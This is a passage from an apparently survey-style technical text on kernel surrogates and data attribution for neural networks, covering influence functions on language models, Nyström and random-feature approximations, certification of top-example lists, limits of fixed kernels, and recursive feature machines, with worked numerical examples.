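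Eshbaugh's second example used California house prices. He trained on middle-income districts and tested on the richest tenth. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle-income districts and 0.086 lower in the richest. Fidelity therefore did not indicate that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate.

These surrogates were linear, whereas Engel and colleagues' kernel surrogates kept nearly all of the network's accuracy, so the objection applies less to theirs. How much it matters also depends on what the surrogate is for. An auditor who wants to know what a network will do needs a surrogate that matches its predictions, including its mistakes. Someone who wants to know why the network predicts well has to check that the surrogate also predicts well on the same inputs.

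### Explaining self-supervised models with landmarks

All these surrogates require labels. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled data, for example by giving two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, extended the approach to such models with a method called KREPES. It computes the empirical NTK of a trained network and writes the embedding as a kernel sum over a small set of landmarks, plus a constant vector:

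f(x) = Σ_l β_l k(x_l, x) + γ

Each β_l is a vector because the output is an embedding. The coefficients start from the main eigenvectors of the landmarks' Gram matrix. One approximate Newton step on the self-supervised loss then changes each β_l by Δβ_l. The influence of landmark l on input x is k(x_l, x)·‖Δβ_l‖.

This score measures how far the step moves the embedding of x but not in which direction, so two landmarks can have equally high scores while pushing the embedding in opposite directions. The step also starts from the kernel's eigenvectors, so it does not follow the same path as the network's training.

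On five data sets, including ImageNet and three tables with about a million rows each, the rank correlation between the surrogate's class probabilities and the network's was between 0.78 and 0.88. The surrogate's accuracy differed from the network's by at most 1.1 points. On Covertype, a data set of forest types, the most influential landmark belonged to the same class as the test input 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the most similar landmark in the network's embedding.

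In their deletion test, Zarvandi and colleagues classified each input by its 50 nearest neighbours in the network's embedding, then removed the ten most influential landmarks from the pool. The prediction's confidence fell by 0.045 to 0.081, compared with 0.0012 or less when they removed ten random examples. Random removal is a weak baseline because ten random examples out of a million will almost never be among the 50 neighbours, so removing them can hardly change the result, whereas influential landmarks tend to lie nearby. Removing the ten nearest neighbours would have been a fairer comparison. The network stayed frozen throughout, so the test does not measure what it would have learned without the removed examples.

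The same caution applies when the method is used for auditing. On a census data set, KREPES ranked gender and family relationship above education and occupation among the features that influential landmarks share with an input. This ranking is a good reason to test the network for reliance on gender, but it does not establish that reliance. One such test is to change the gender entry and measure how the embedding changes.

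### Tests on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation of H called EK-FAC to scale influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million in the largest earlier application. The estimates were competitive with those of much slower methods, but this comparison tests the approximation, not whether the estimates predict the effect of retraining. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a model's parameters can change without a change in its behaviour.

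Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. For each fact stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N highest-scoring documents for a question about it.

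TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent under the same change. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the question, TRAK's result dropped almost to zero. Similarity between last-layer representations did badly throughout. BM25, a standard search method that only compares words, did well, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

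Low scores for repeated facts can be correct. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, as with the two copies of the example at 1. Even a method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing each document could then fail to distinguish these documents from irrelevant ones.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to a different cause, though. The usual loss for language models has a gradient equal to (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct next word. If the model has learned a word so well that p = 0.99, the gradient shrinks to a hundredth, even if that word states the fact in question. Averaging over all the words in a document then buries what is left. For one simple method, which takes the inner product of two gradients, they measured the effect of each remedy with 50 documents per fact and distractors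 present:

| Gradient | All words | Ten highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 35% | 100% |

In TRAK, the same change means dropping the coefficient 1 − pᵢ and ranking by the kernel alone. The three-input example suggests why this can help, since the training error at a well-fitted point also understated the effect of removing that point.

They then used a separate collection of real facts to check the log-odds gradient by retraining. After they removed the documents that the modified TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its factual accuracy fell by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original TRAK. For EK-FAC, both remedies together increased the fall from 30 to 46 per cent. Choosing only the top words made little difference here. The tests cover only one-word answers and fine-tuning on a single task, so the results may not hold for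 long answers or pre-training.

Other recent work suggests that kernel descriptions are well suited to fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearisation when fine-tuning stays close to the original parameters. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the NTK of a language model changes in size during fine-tuning but that its direction, measured by cosine similarity between Gram matrices, remains stable. If the kernel changed only in size, each training example would have the same coefficient for every query.

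A cosine close to 1 does not guarantee this. For example, if two inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and their similarity to each other falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the Gram matrices before and after the change have a cosine of 0.998. Yet the smaller eigenvalue doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, which halves the squared norm needed to give the inputs opposite labels.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) uses a kernel surrogate for a different purpose, to predict a model's performance from the set of tasks in its training data. The kernel therefore compares sets of tasks. Unlike a linear surrogate, the kernel surrogate can represent tasks that help only in combination. Its estimates correlated 25 per cent more strongly with the effects of leaving out single tasks than those of existing methods did. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters,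 attribution accuracy improved by 18 per cent.

### Kernel eigenvectors as features

A kernel can also describe what a network has learned without listing training examples. Each eigenvector of the Gram matrix assigns a number to every input in a data set, and so does a feature such as "the next word is a verb". *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match known features.

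The first model was a small network trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. Researchers already knew that such a network represents the numbers as waves of different frequencies, such as cos(2πka/29) for k from 1 to 14. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. Lin compared these two groups with sets of 28 known waves, where a score of 28 means a group contains the whole set. The first group scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in the sum a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

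The first match existed before training because it follows from the architecture and the input encoding. Only the second is evidence of learning, since it developed during training and grew fastest around the time the network began to solve examples it had not seen.

A small transformer solves the same problem with only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In the run that Lin reports, it used two. Small groups of eigenvectors from several layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 for the corresponding waves.

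The third model was Gemma-3-270M, a pre-trained language model with 270 million parameters. Lin used 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and 14 grammatical features of the word that the model predicted next. For each feature, she used half of the passages to choose the best of the top 25 directions from each layer, then tested it on the other half. A score of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. As a baseline, she ran principal component analysis on the model's internal activations, with the same number of directions.

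| Feature of the predicted word | NTK eigenvectors | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better than the baseline on 13 of the 14 features, by about 0.03 on average over all 14. The margin is small, and the baseline is simple. Lin notes that 1,024 passages are probably too few to train a sparse autoencoder, a more common tool for finding features, so the experiment does not show whether eigenvectors or sparse autoencoders work better when data are plentiful.

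The results are correlational. An eigenvector can separate verbs from other words even if the model does not use that direction to choose its next word. To test whether the model uses it, someone would have to change the model along that direction and check whether its predictions change as expected.

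## Do the guarantees survive approximation on large data sets?

Some of the surrogates for large networks relied on landmarks and shortened gradients because the computation needed for exact kernel calculations grows quickly. The same shortcuts let kernel methods handle millions of training examples, but they also change the model, so an auditor has to know which of the earlier proofs still apply.

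### The cost of an exact fit

The Gram matrix takes 20 GB for 50,000 examples and 8 TB for a million, at 8 bytes an entry. Solving the kernel ridge equations directly for n examples takes about n³/3 multiplications, so going from 50,000 examples to a million multiplies the computation by 8,000. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2024), in *Have ASkotch*, considered direct solving unsuitable for data sets of about 10,000 examples or more.

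Iterative solvers instead start with a guess for the coefficients and improve it step by step. A standard solver multiplies the whole Gram matrix by a vector at each step, which takes about n² operations. It can compute the matrix one block at a time and discard each block after use, so it doesn't have to store the whole matrix. *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels* (2026) applies this method to a statistical testing problem with 500,000 points. The computation needed 5.5 GB of memory instead of about 1 TB and added no approximation error, but it was about 50 times slower than working with a stored matrix of the same size.

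Kernels computed from neural networks take more computation per entry because the gradients are so long. Engel and colleagues needed 389 hours to compute the trace NTK for ResNet-18, but only 1.12 hours after randomly projecting each gradient to 10,240 numbers. For BERT, projection cut the time from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes. They now consider their layer-by-layer method of computing the full kernel inefficient, so these ratios probably overstate how much longer the full kernel has to take.

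### Random Fourier features

One way to avoid the Gram matrix is to replace the kernel's infinite list of features with a finite random one. Bochner's theorem makes this possible for kernels that depend only on x − z. It states that a continuous function of x − z that equals 1 at zero is a kernel exactly when it is the average of cos(w·(x − z)) over some probability distribution of w. For the Gaussian kernel, each coordinate of w is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/ℓ.

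Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht turned the theorem into an algorithm in 2007. A common version works as follows:

1. Draw a frequency w from the kernel's distribution and a phase b uniformly between 0 and 2π. Define the feature φ(x) = √2 cos(w·x + b).
2. Multiply the features of two inputs. By a standard identity, φ(x)φ(z) = cos(w·(x − z)) + cos(w·(x + z) + 2b). Averaging over b removes the last term, and averaging over w turns the other one into k(x, z).
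3. Repeat with D independent draws and average the D products. This average is the approximate kernel value.

Ridge regression on these D features requires solving D equations instead of n. With 17,000 features, the matrix for these equations takes 2.3 GB, regardless of the number of examples.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value, shows how many features are enough. Each product lies between −2 and 2, so the probability of an error of at least ε on a given pair is at most 2exp(−Dε²/8). For an error below 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, this requires

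D ≥ 8 ln(200)/0.05² ≈ 17,000

Halving the error takes four times as many features. To cover every pair among 10,000 examples with the same confidence, D only has to rise to about 74,000, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The inequality is conservative. For two dissimilar inputs, the products have a variance of about 1, and a normal approximation suggests that roughly 2,700 features would be enough for one pair. Using both the cosine and the sine of each w·x also reduces the number that the inequality requires for one pair, to about 8,500.

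A small kernel error can still become a larger error in the prediction. Suppose every kernel value is within ε of the exact one, and let a′ᵢ be the coefficients fitted with the approximate kernel. Subtracting the two sets of kernel ridge equations shows that the prediction at x changes by at most

ε · Σᵢ|a′ᵢ| · (1 + Σᵢ|wᵢ(x)|)

where wᵢ(x) are the exact model's label weights. In the three-input example with λ = 0.1, the absolute coefficients add up to 3.48 and the absolute label weights at x = 2 to 1.31. If the new coefficients have a similar total, a kernel error of 0.05 could move the prediction of 0.530 by up to 0.40.

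The approximate model also behaves differently far from the data, because it is a finite sum of cosines and does not fade to zero as a sum of Gaussian bumps does. For the Laplacian kernel on one coordinate, the frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extremely large values. Yadav and colleagues found that adding random features generally made models more robust to attacks, except for Laplacian models fitted with squared error. The robustness of Laplacian models also varied a lot, partly because of these large frequencies, they suggest. An attack test on an exact kernel machine is therefore poor evidence about its random-feature version.

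### The Nyström approximation

The Nyström method takes its features from the data. It chooses m landmarks z₁, …, z_m, usually from among the training inputs, and approximates every function k(·, x) by the closest weighted sum of the functions k(·, z_l). Write K_m for the landmarks' Gram matrix and k_m(x) for the list of similarities between x and the landmarks. The closest sum is the projection of k(·, x) onto the landmark functions. It has the coefficients K_m⁻¹k_m(x), because the projection must agree with k(·, x) at every landmark. The inner product of two projections gives the approximate kernel

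k̂(x, z) = k_m(x)ᵀ K_m⁻¹ k_m(z)

This equals k(x, z) if either input is a landmark. Otherwise the error is at most P(x)P(z), where P is the power function from the error bounds, computed with the landmarks in place of the training inputs.

Kernel ridge regression with k̂ produces a function Σ_l b_l k(·, z_l), with one term per landmark. If C is the n by m table of similarities between training examples and landmarks, the coefficients satisfy

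(CᵀC + λK_m) b = Cᵀy

The fit uses all n labels but requires solving only m equations. The earlier two-term model with landmarks at 1 and 3, which predicted 0.456 at x = 2, is the Nyström version of the three-input example.

The number of landmarks needed depends on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Directions with eigenvalues far below λ hardly affect the fit, so a common guide is the effective dimension, also called the effective degrees of freedom. In the earlier three-input example, it was 2.64 for λ = 0.1 and 1.39 for λ = 1. Rounding up suggests three landmarks for the first and two for the second.

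Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, use the effective dimension to set the number of landmarks for network kernels, but call this a heuristic. With λ = 10, it gave 496 landmarks for MNIST and 1,235 for Adult, close to numbers they had chosen by hand. The kernel approximation error, measured by the sum of k(x, x) − k̂(x, x) over the data, fell by only about 40 per cent each time the number of landmarks doubled, and the curve had no bend to suggest where to stop.

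The missing part can be small even when the landmarks leave out a whole group. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that if a group accounts for 1 per cent of the sum of k(x, x), the missing part can be 1 per cent or less even if no landmark comes from that group. An auditor who cares about a minority group therefore has to check the approximation error for that group separately.

### The largest fits of 2025 and 2026

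Rathore and colleagues ran the largest recent full fit among these methods, on 100 million taxi trips, with one 48 GB graphics processor and a 24-hour limit. Their solver, ASkotch, updates a random block of coefficients at a time. They report that full kernel ridge regression predicted at least as well as versions with landmarks across 23 tasks.

Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, used landmarks to train a model on 917 million taxi trips in about five hours. On HIGGS, a data set of particle collisions, their solver handled up to 3.2 million landmarks. Accuracy kept improving as they added landmarks, but slowly. Increasing the number from 200,000 to 3.2 million raised the ranking score from 0.8232 to 0.8277 and the training time from 0.9 to 14.7 hours.

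Their results partly conflict with the claim that full fits are better. On HIGGS, BLOKS scored 0.8254 with 400,000 landmarks, while ASkotch scored 0.8237 with all 8.8 million training examples. Vitale and colleagues suspect that ASkotch had not solved its equations as accurately. The difference is small, and each group was testing its own solver. The full model also needs one kernel evaluation per training example for every prediction. On the full taxi data, Vitale and colleagues could not finish one round of ASkotch predictions within 24 hours.

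In *Fast kernel methods*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) processed ten billion examples in about a minute. Each input had only one coordinate, and they replaced the kernel's infinite list of features with about 4,300 Fourier waves. The method's fast transforms run on graphics processors for up to three coordinates, so we can infer little from this result about images or text.

A "full" fit by an iterative solver is still approximate, but an auditor can check how far it is from the exact one. Let r = y − (K + λI)a be the residual of the kernel ridge equations at the solver's coefficients a. Correcting the coefficients multiplies the part of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue d by 1/(d + λ). This changes the function by at most √d/(d + λ) times the size of that part, measured in the function's norm, and the factor never exceeds 1/(2√λ). The solver's function is therefore within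 ‖r‖/(2√λ) of the exact one in norm, and for a Gaussian kernel the same limit applies to the error in every prediction. With a million examples, λ = 100 and an error of 0.001 in each equation, the limit is 0.05. The check requires one pass through the Gram matrix.

### Which guarantees remain?

Random features and landmarks both replace k with another inner product of feature vectors, so the approximate model is an exact kernel machine for a different kernel. With λ above zero, the data still determine a unique function, the predictions are still linear in the labels, and the formulas for leave-one-out residuals and stability still hold with the new kernel. These results assume that the frequencies or landmarks are fixed, so an auditor needs a record of them to reproduce the model.

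Deletion requires more care when the deleted example is also a landmark. In the two-landmark model, deleting the example at 3 raises the prediction at 2 to 1.106 if its input remains a landmark, and to 1.077 if the landmark is removed too. The formula gives 1.106, but someone who has withdrawn their data would want the landmark removed, because otherwise the model still contains their input.

The limit on how fast the output can change also holds under approximation. A Nyström function belongs to the original RKHS, so its norm and the original distances give a valid certificate. At x = 2, the two-landmark model's sign is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the exact model. A random-feature model lies outside the Gaussian RKHS, so its certificate has to use distances between the random feature vectors.

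Bounds on the distance from the true function, however, assume that it lies in the kernel's RKHS. An approximate kernel with m features has an RKHS of at most m dimensions. The true function will rarely lie exactly in such a space, so a valid bound needs an extra term for the part the approximation leaves out.

Explanations can change much more than predictions. The table compares contributions at x = 2 in the exact model and in the model with landmarks at 1 and 3. The landmark model is written as a sum over all three training examples with the kernel k̂.

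| Training input | Exact contribution | Nyström contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.031 | −0.430 |
| 1 | 1.267 | 1.630 |
| 3 | −0.706 | −0.744 |
| Total | 0.530 | 0.456 |

The approximation lowers the prediction by 0.074 but multiplies the contribution of the example at 0 by 14. It raises that example's similarity to x = 2 from 0.135 to 0.330 and changes its coefficient from −0.231 to −1.304. The approximate prediction also equals the sum of two landmark terms, 1.143 and −0.687, neither of which includes the example at 0. Each list of terms adds up exactly to its prediction, so an exact sum is no evidence that a list matches the original model's explanation.

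### False confidence far from the landmarks

The most dangerous failure is in the Gaussian process variance, which should be large where a prediction has little support from the data. In the exact model, the prior variance of the function's value at x is k(x, x), which is 1 everywhere for a Gaussian kernel. The Nyström model uses k̂(x, x) instead. Far from the landmarks, all the similarities in k_m(x) approach zero, and so does k̂(x, x). The model then predicts a value near zero, with almost no variance, in a region where it has no data.

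The variance of the Nyström model, given the data, is

λ k_m(x)ᵀ (CᵀC + λK_m)⁻¹ k_m(x)

The next table compares it with the exact variance in the three-input example, again with landmarks at 1 and 3. The last column adds back the part of the kernel that the landmarks miss, k(x, x) − k̂(x, x).

| x | Exact variance | Nyström variance | With the missing part added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
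| 2 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The uncorrected variance falls as x moves away from the data, when it should rise. It is also badly wrong at x = 2, halfway between the two landmarks, where the exact model gives a 19 per cent probability that the function is negative and the Nyström model gives 2 per cent. The correction removes most of the error and takes little computation, because it uses only similarities to the landmarks. The corrected variance is still not exact, as the value at x = 1 shows.

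Random features cause the same problem for a different reason. Their kernel value k̂(x, x) does not shrink with distance from the data, but the model has only D weights. Once the examples greatly outnumber the features, the data can determine all the weights closely, and the variance becomes small everywhere, even far from any example. An auditor can test for either failure by checking the variance at inputs far outside the data. With a Gaussian kernel, it should return to k(x, x).

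### Certifying a list of top examples

People who use kernel explanations often look only at the few highest-scoring examples. Even a small kernel error can change which examples those are. If the fifth and sixth scores are 0.500 and 0.499, an error of 0.001 in each can swap them.

Mukherjee and colleagues address this problem with CAIRN, which builds on KREPES, the landmark method for self-supervised models. Like KREPES, CAIRN computes a score by multiplying a kernel value by the distance the landmark's coefficients moved. For a large network, it estimates the kernel value from random combinations of the network's outputs and randomly shortened gradients, and it uses a formula to calculate the variance these random choices cause. For the shortening step, the formula came within 4 per cent of the measured variance, whereas standard bounds overstated it by up to 2.5 times.

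The fixed-fit certificate takes the landmarks and fitted coefficients as given:

1. Before estimating the scores, set an upper limit on the variance of each one, and divide the allowed failure probability δ among the m landmarks.
2. Draw new random combinations and a new projection, independent of the fit, and compute the scores.
3. Use Chebyshev's inequality to put an error margin around each score. With equal shares of δ, the margin is √(m/δ) standard deviations.
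4. Certify the top K landmarks only if the lowest of their scores, minus its margin, exceeds every other score plus its margin.

The probability of issuing a wrong certificate for that query is at most δ, but this requires a very wide margin. With 1,000 landmarks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 141 standard deviations on each side, so many correct lists will not be certified. The certificate also covers only the error in the kernel values. It does not show that other landmarks would lead to the same list, or that the listed examples influenced the network's training.

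The repeated-fit certificate asks whether the list would stay the same if someone fitted the coefficients again. Suppose the kernel estimate has mean κ and variance V, and the distance moved by the coefficients has mean ω and variance τ² across fits. If the two are independent, the variance of their product is

Vω² + κ²τ² + Vτ²

More random combinations or longer projected gradients can shrink V towards zero, but κ²τ² remains, so the error margin has a minimum that extra kernel computation cannot lower.

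Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic network, 64 data points and 12 landmarks. The gap between the fifth and sixth scores was 0.000025. The margin required for a certificate was 0.0019, about 76 times the gap, and the floor alone was 0.0007, or 28 times. A larger kernel budget could therefore reduce the margin by nearly two thirds, and the auditor still could not certify the top five. The auditor would have to make the fit itself less variable or end the list at a wider gap.

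The floor is estimated from a limited number of fits and has not been proven as a bound. It limits the certificate, but the list may still be stable, since scores with overlapping margins can come out in the same order every time. On Adult and MNIST, the ten landmarks whose coefficients moved furthest overlapped by 97 to 100 per cent across random seeds.

A stable list may still contain examples that matter little. Mukherjee and colleagues removed those ten landmarks and classified each input by its nearest remaining neighbours. This lowered confidence more than any of the 20 random deletions did in only two of six settings.

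## What can a fixed kernel not learn, and does a learned kernel repair it?

Most guarantees for kernel machines require choosing the kernel before seeing the labels. The choice of kernel also affects how many examples the model needs. Suppose an outcome depends on a single unknown combination of 100 measurements. A Gaussian kernel with one length scale treats every direction in the input space alike, so it cannot give extra weight to the combination that matters. A neural network can adjust its first layer to that combination during training.

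### A limit for rotation-invariant kernels

A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating all inputs in the same way leaves every kernel value unchanged. Gaussian, Laplacian and polynomial kernels have this property. So do the neural tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks with normally distributed initial weights.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a limit for all such kernels. Draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, where every rotation-invariant kernel has the form h(x·z/d). Split the target function f into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, written f_≤ℓ, and the remainder f_>ℓ. Let R(f) be the smallest mean squared error that any sum Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) can achieve on f. If n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ) for a fixed integer ℓ and a fixed δ > 0, then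 for every ε > 0, with probability approaching 1 as d grows,

|R(f) − R(f_≤ℓ) − ‖f_>ℓ‖²| ≤ ε ‖f‖ ‖f_>ℓ‖

The norms measure average squared size on the sphere, and h only has to be square-integrable. The model misses essentially everything in the target above degree ℓ. This holds even if someone who knows the target chooses the coefficients, so a better loss or a better λ can't fix it.

For the target x₁³ − 3x₁ with d = 100, the parts of degree 2 or less are almost zero, so the theorem applies with ℓ = 2. A kernel method then needs about 100³, or one million, examples before it can do much better than always predicting the average.

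The theorem describes the limit of large d, so one million is only a rough guide. A counting argument gives a definite bound at d = 100. After a small correction to its linear term, the target is x₁³ − 2.94x₁, which belongs to a 171,600-dimensional space of cubic functions on the sphere. Neither the kernel nor the input distribution favours any direction in that space, and n examples give only n kernel functions. On average over draws of the examples, the best coefficients therefore explain at most n/171,600 of the target's variance. This is 5.8 per cent with 10,000 examples, and explaining 90 per cent takes at least 154,000.

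The unknown direction consists of only 100 numbers. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that a network with one hidden unit can learn a target that is also a single unit from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 for d = 100, ignoring constants. The corresponding kernel method's error stays above a fixed positive level if the number of examples grows only as a power of d, whatever the power.

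For a sum of such cubics, one per input, the 2019 paper showed only that a small network can represent the target well when the first-layer weights are chosen with knowledge of the target. The paper cites no general result that gradient descent would find those weights, so its findings do not show that networks easily learn every target of this type.

### When fixed kernels do as well

The theorem assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. In real data, the directions that matter for the label often also vary most. Ghorbani and colleagues modelled this in 2020 by letting d₀ relevant directions have r² times the variance of the others. The number of examples that kernel ridge regression needs then depends on an effective dimension,

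d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples, up to constants and logarithms. With 1,024 inputs and 16 relevant directions, the requirement for a cubic changes as follows:

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for a cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel method does about as well as if someone had told it which 16 directions matter.

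Images have this favourable structure to some extent. Coarse patterns of light and dark contain most of the variation between images and most of the information about what they show. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the fine detail of all training and test images, which spreads the variation more evenly across directions. Kernel methods and two-layer networks had similar accuracy on the original images, but the kernel methods got worse much faster as the noise increased. The researchers saw the same effect when they replaced the coarse patterns with noise, which made the label depend on the remaining fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network also lost much less accuracy from this second change than its tangent kernel did.

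### The record on image benchmarks

Kernels derived from convolutional networks are not rotation-invariant, because they depend on which pixels are neighbours. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported about 77 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network. Later that year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached 89 per cent with an improved convolutional kernel, but the best networks had already passed 95 per cent.

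The gap can be much smaller on easier benchmarks. In Yadav and colleagues' robustness tests, standard kernel machines were nearly as accurate as neural networks on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images.

### Recursive feature machines

A kernel method can also learn which directions matter. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduced recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel machine and adjusting a matrix M in its kernel. M has one row and one column per input feature, and a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel uses (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) in place of the squared distance between x and z. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary kernel, and the method then repeats three steps.

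1. Fit a kernel machine f with the current M.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lists the slopes of the output along each feature. This gradient is taken with respect to the input, whereas the neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the parameters.
3. Replace M with the average gradient outer product (AGOP), (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared slope along one feature. The off-diagonal entries show whether the slopes along two features tend to have the same sign. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the output changes most. The next fit therefore gives more weight to differences between inputs along those directions and less to differences along others.

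### One update with two features

The example has four inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The label is 1 if the first feature is 1, and −1 otherwise, so the second feature is irrelevant. The kernel is Gaussian with length scale 1, and λ = 0.1.

Kernel ridge regression gives each example a coefficient of 1.366 times its label. The fitted function's slope along feature 1 is 1.331 at all four inputs. Its slope along feature 2 is 0.326 at two inputs and −0.326 at the other two, because the bumps fade with distance in every direction. The products of the two slopes average to zero, so the AGOP is diagonal, with entries 1.331² = 1.771 and 0.326² = 0.106.

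The new kernel is exp(−(1.771(x₁ − z₁)² + 0.106(x₂ − z₂)²)/2). It is Gaussian, with a length scale of 0.75 for feature 1 and 3.07 for feature 2. The table shows two updates and their effect on the prediction at (1, 2), where the correct output is 1.

| Updates | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Similarity of (0, 0) and (1, 0) | Similarity of (0, 0) and (0, 1) | Prediction at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
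| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1.771 | 0.106 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 1.308 | 0.002 | 0.520 | 0.999 | 0.904 |

Under the original kernel, (1, 2) is far from all the data, so the prediction there shrinks towards zero. After two updates, feature 2 has almost no effect on the model's predictions, so the prediction at (1, 2) nearly equals the output at the training inputs with label 1.

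A feature with a weak but real effect can disappear in the same way. One remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M. Another is to take a power of the AGOP, usually the square root, according to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026). In this example, the square root would reduce the ratio of the two weights after one update from 17 to 4.

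M can only rescale and mix the original features, so it does not help when every feature matters equally. The classifier 4x₁x₂, which separated the red points from the blue ones, has the gradient (4x₂, 4x₁), and its AGOP over the four points is 16 times the identity matrix. The update therefore only rescales the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)², one of three kernels that *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) uses.

### Can the first fit find the right directions?

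The first fit can reveal how to improve the unsuitable kernel it uses, even with too few examples to predict accurately. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for inputs made of d random signs and a target that is a polynomial in a few unknown combinations of them. If the part of the target with degree at most p already involves all those combinations, about d^(p+δ) examples, with δ between 0 and 1, are enough for the main eigenvectors of the AGOP to identify them. Accurate prediction with the original kernel requires about d^q examples, where q is the degree of the whole target.

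One of their test targets is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is an unknown combination of 100 inputs. Its linear part reveals the direction, so p = 1 and q = 4. Ignoring constants, 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples could be enough to find the direction, compared with 100 million for accurate prediction. The first fit misses the degree-4 part, which accounts for about half of the target's variance, but its slopes already reveal the direction.

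The theorem also requires that no small group of inputs dominates the relevant combinations, although the experiments suggest that the method works more widely. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement when the target has no low-degree part. The cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ was hard because it lacks such a part.

Zhu and colleagues prove that one update stretches the relevant directions compared with the others. They only conjecture how much this reduces the number of examples the second fit needs. In simulations with 100 inputs, further updates substantially improved the estimated directions and the predictions.

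### Do networks learn features in the same way?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed the method from a hypothesis about neural networks. They propose that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's inputs. The linear network f(x) = v(u·x) meets this condition exactly, because its gradient is vu everywhere. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The proofs cover only special cases, such as training one layer from zero on a single example, so the evidence for ordinary networks is correlational.

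The AGOP can still be useful for auditing a network, because it can be computed for any differentiable model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, with 90.8 per cent accuracy. The AGOP suggested that the network relied on the eyes. They then replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. Changing the images in this way tests the explanation, which displaying the matrix alone does not do.

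### Results on tabular data

The 121 tabular tasks also show how much the learned matrix adds to an ordinary kernel machine:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, Laplacian kernel | 85.4 |
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 83.8 |
| Ridge regression with a neural tangent kernel | 82.7 |
| Random forest | 82.0 |
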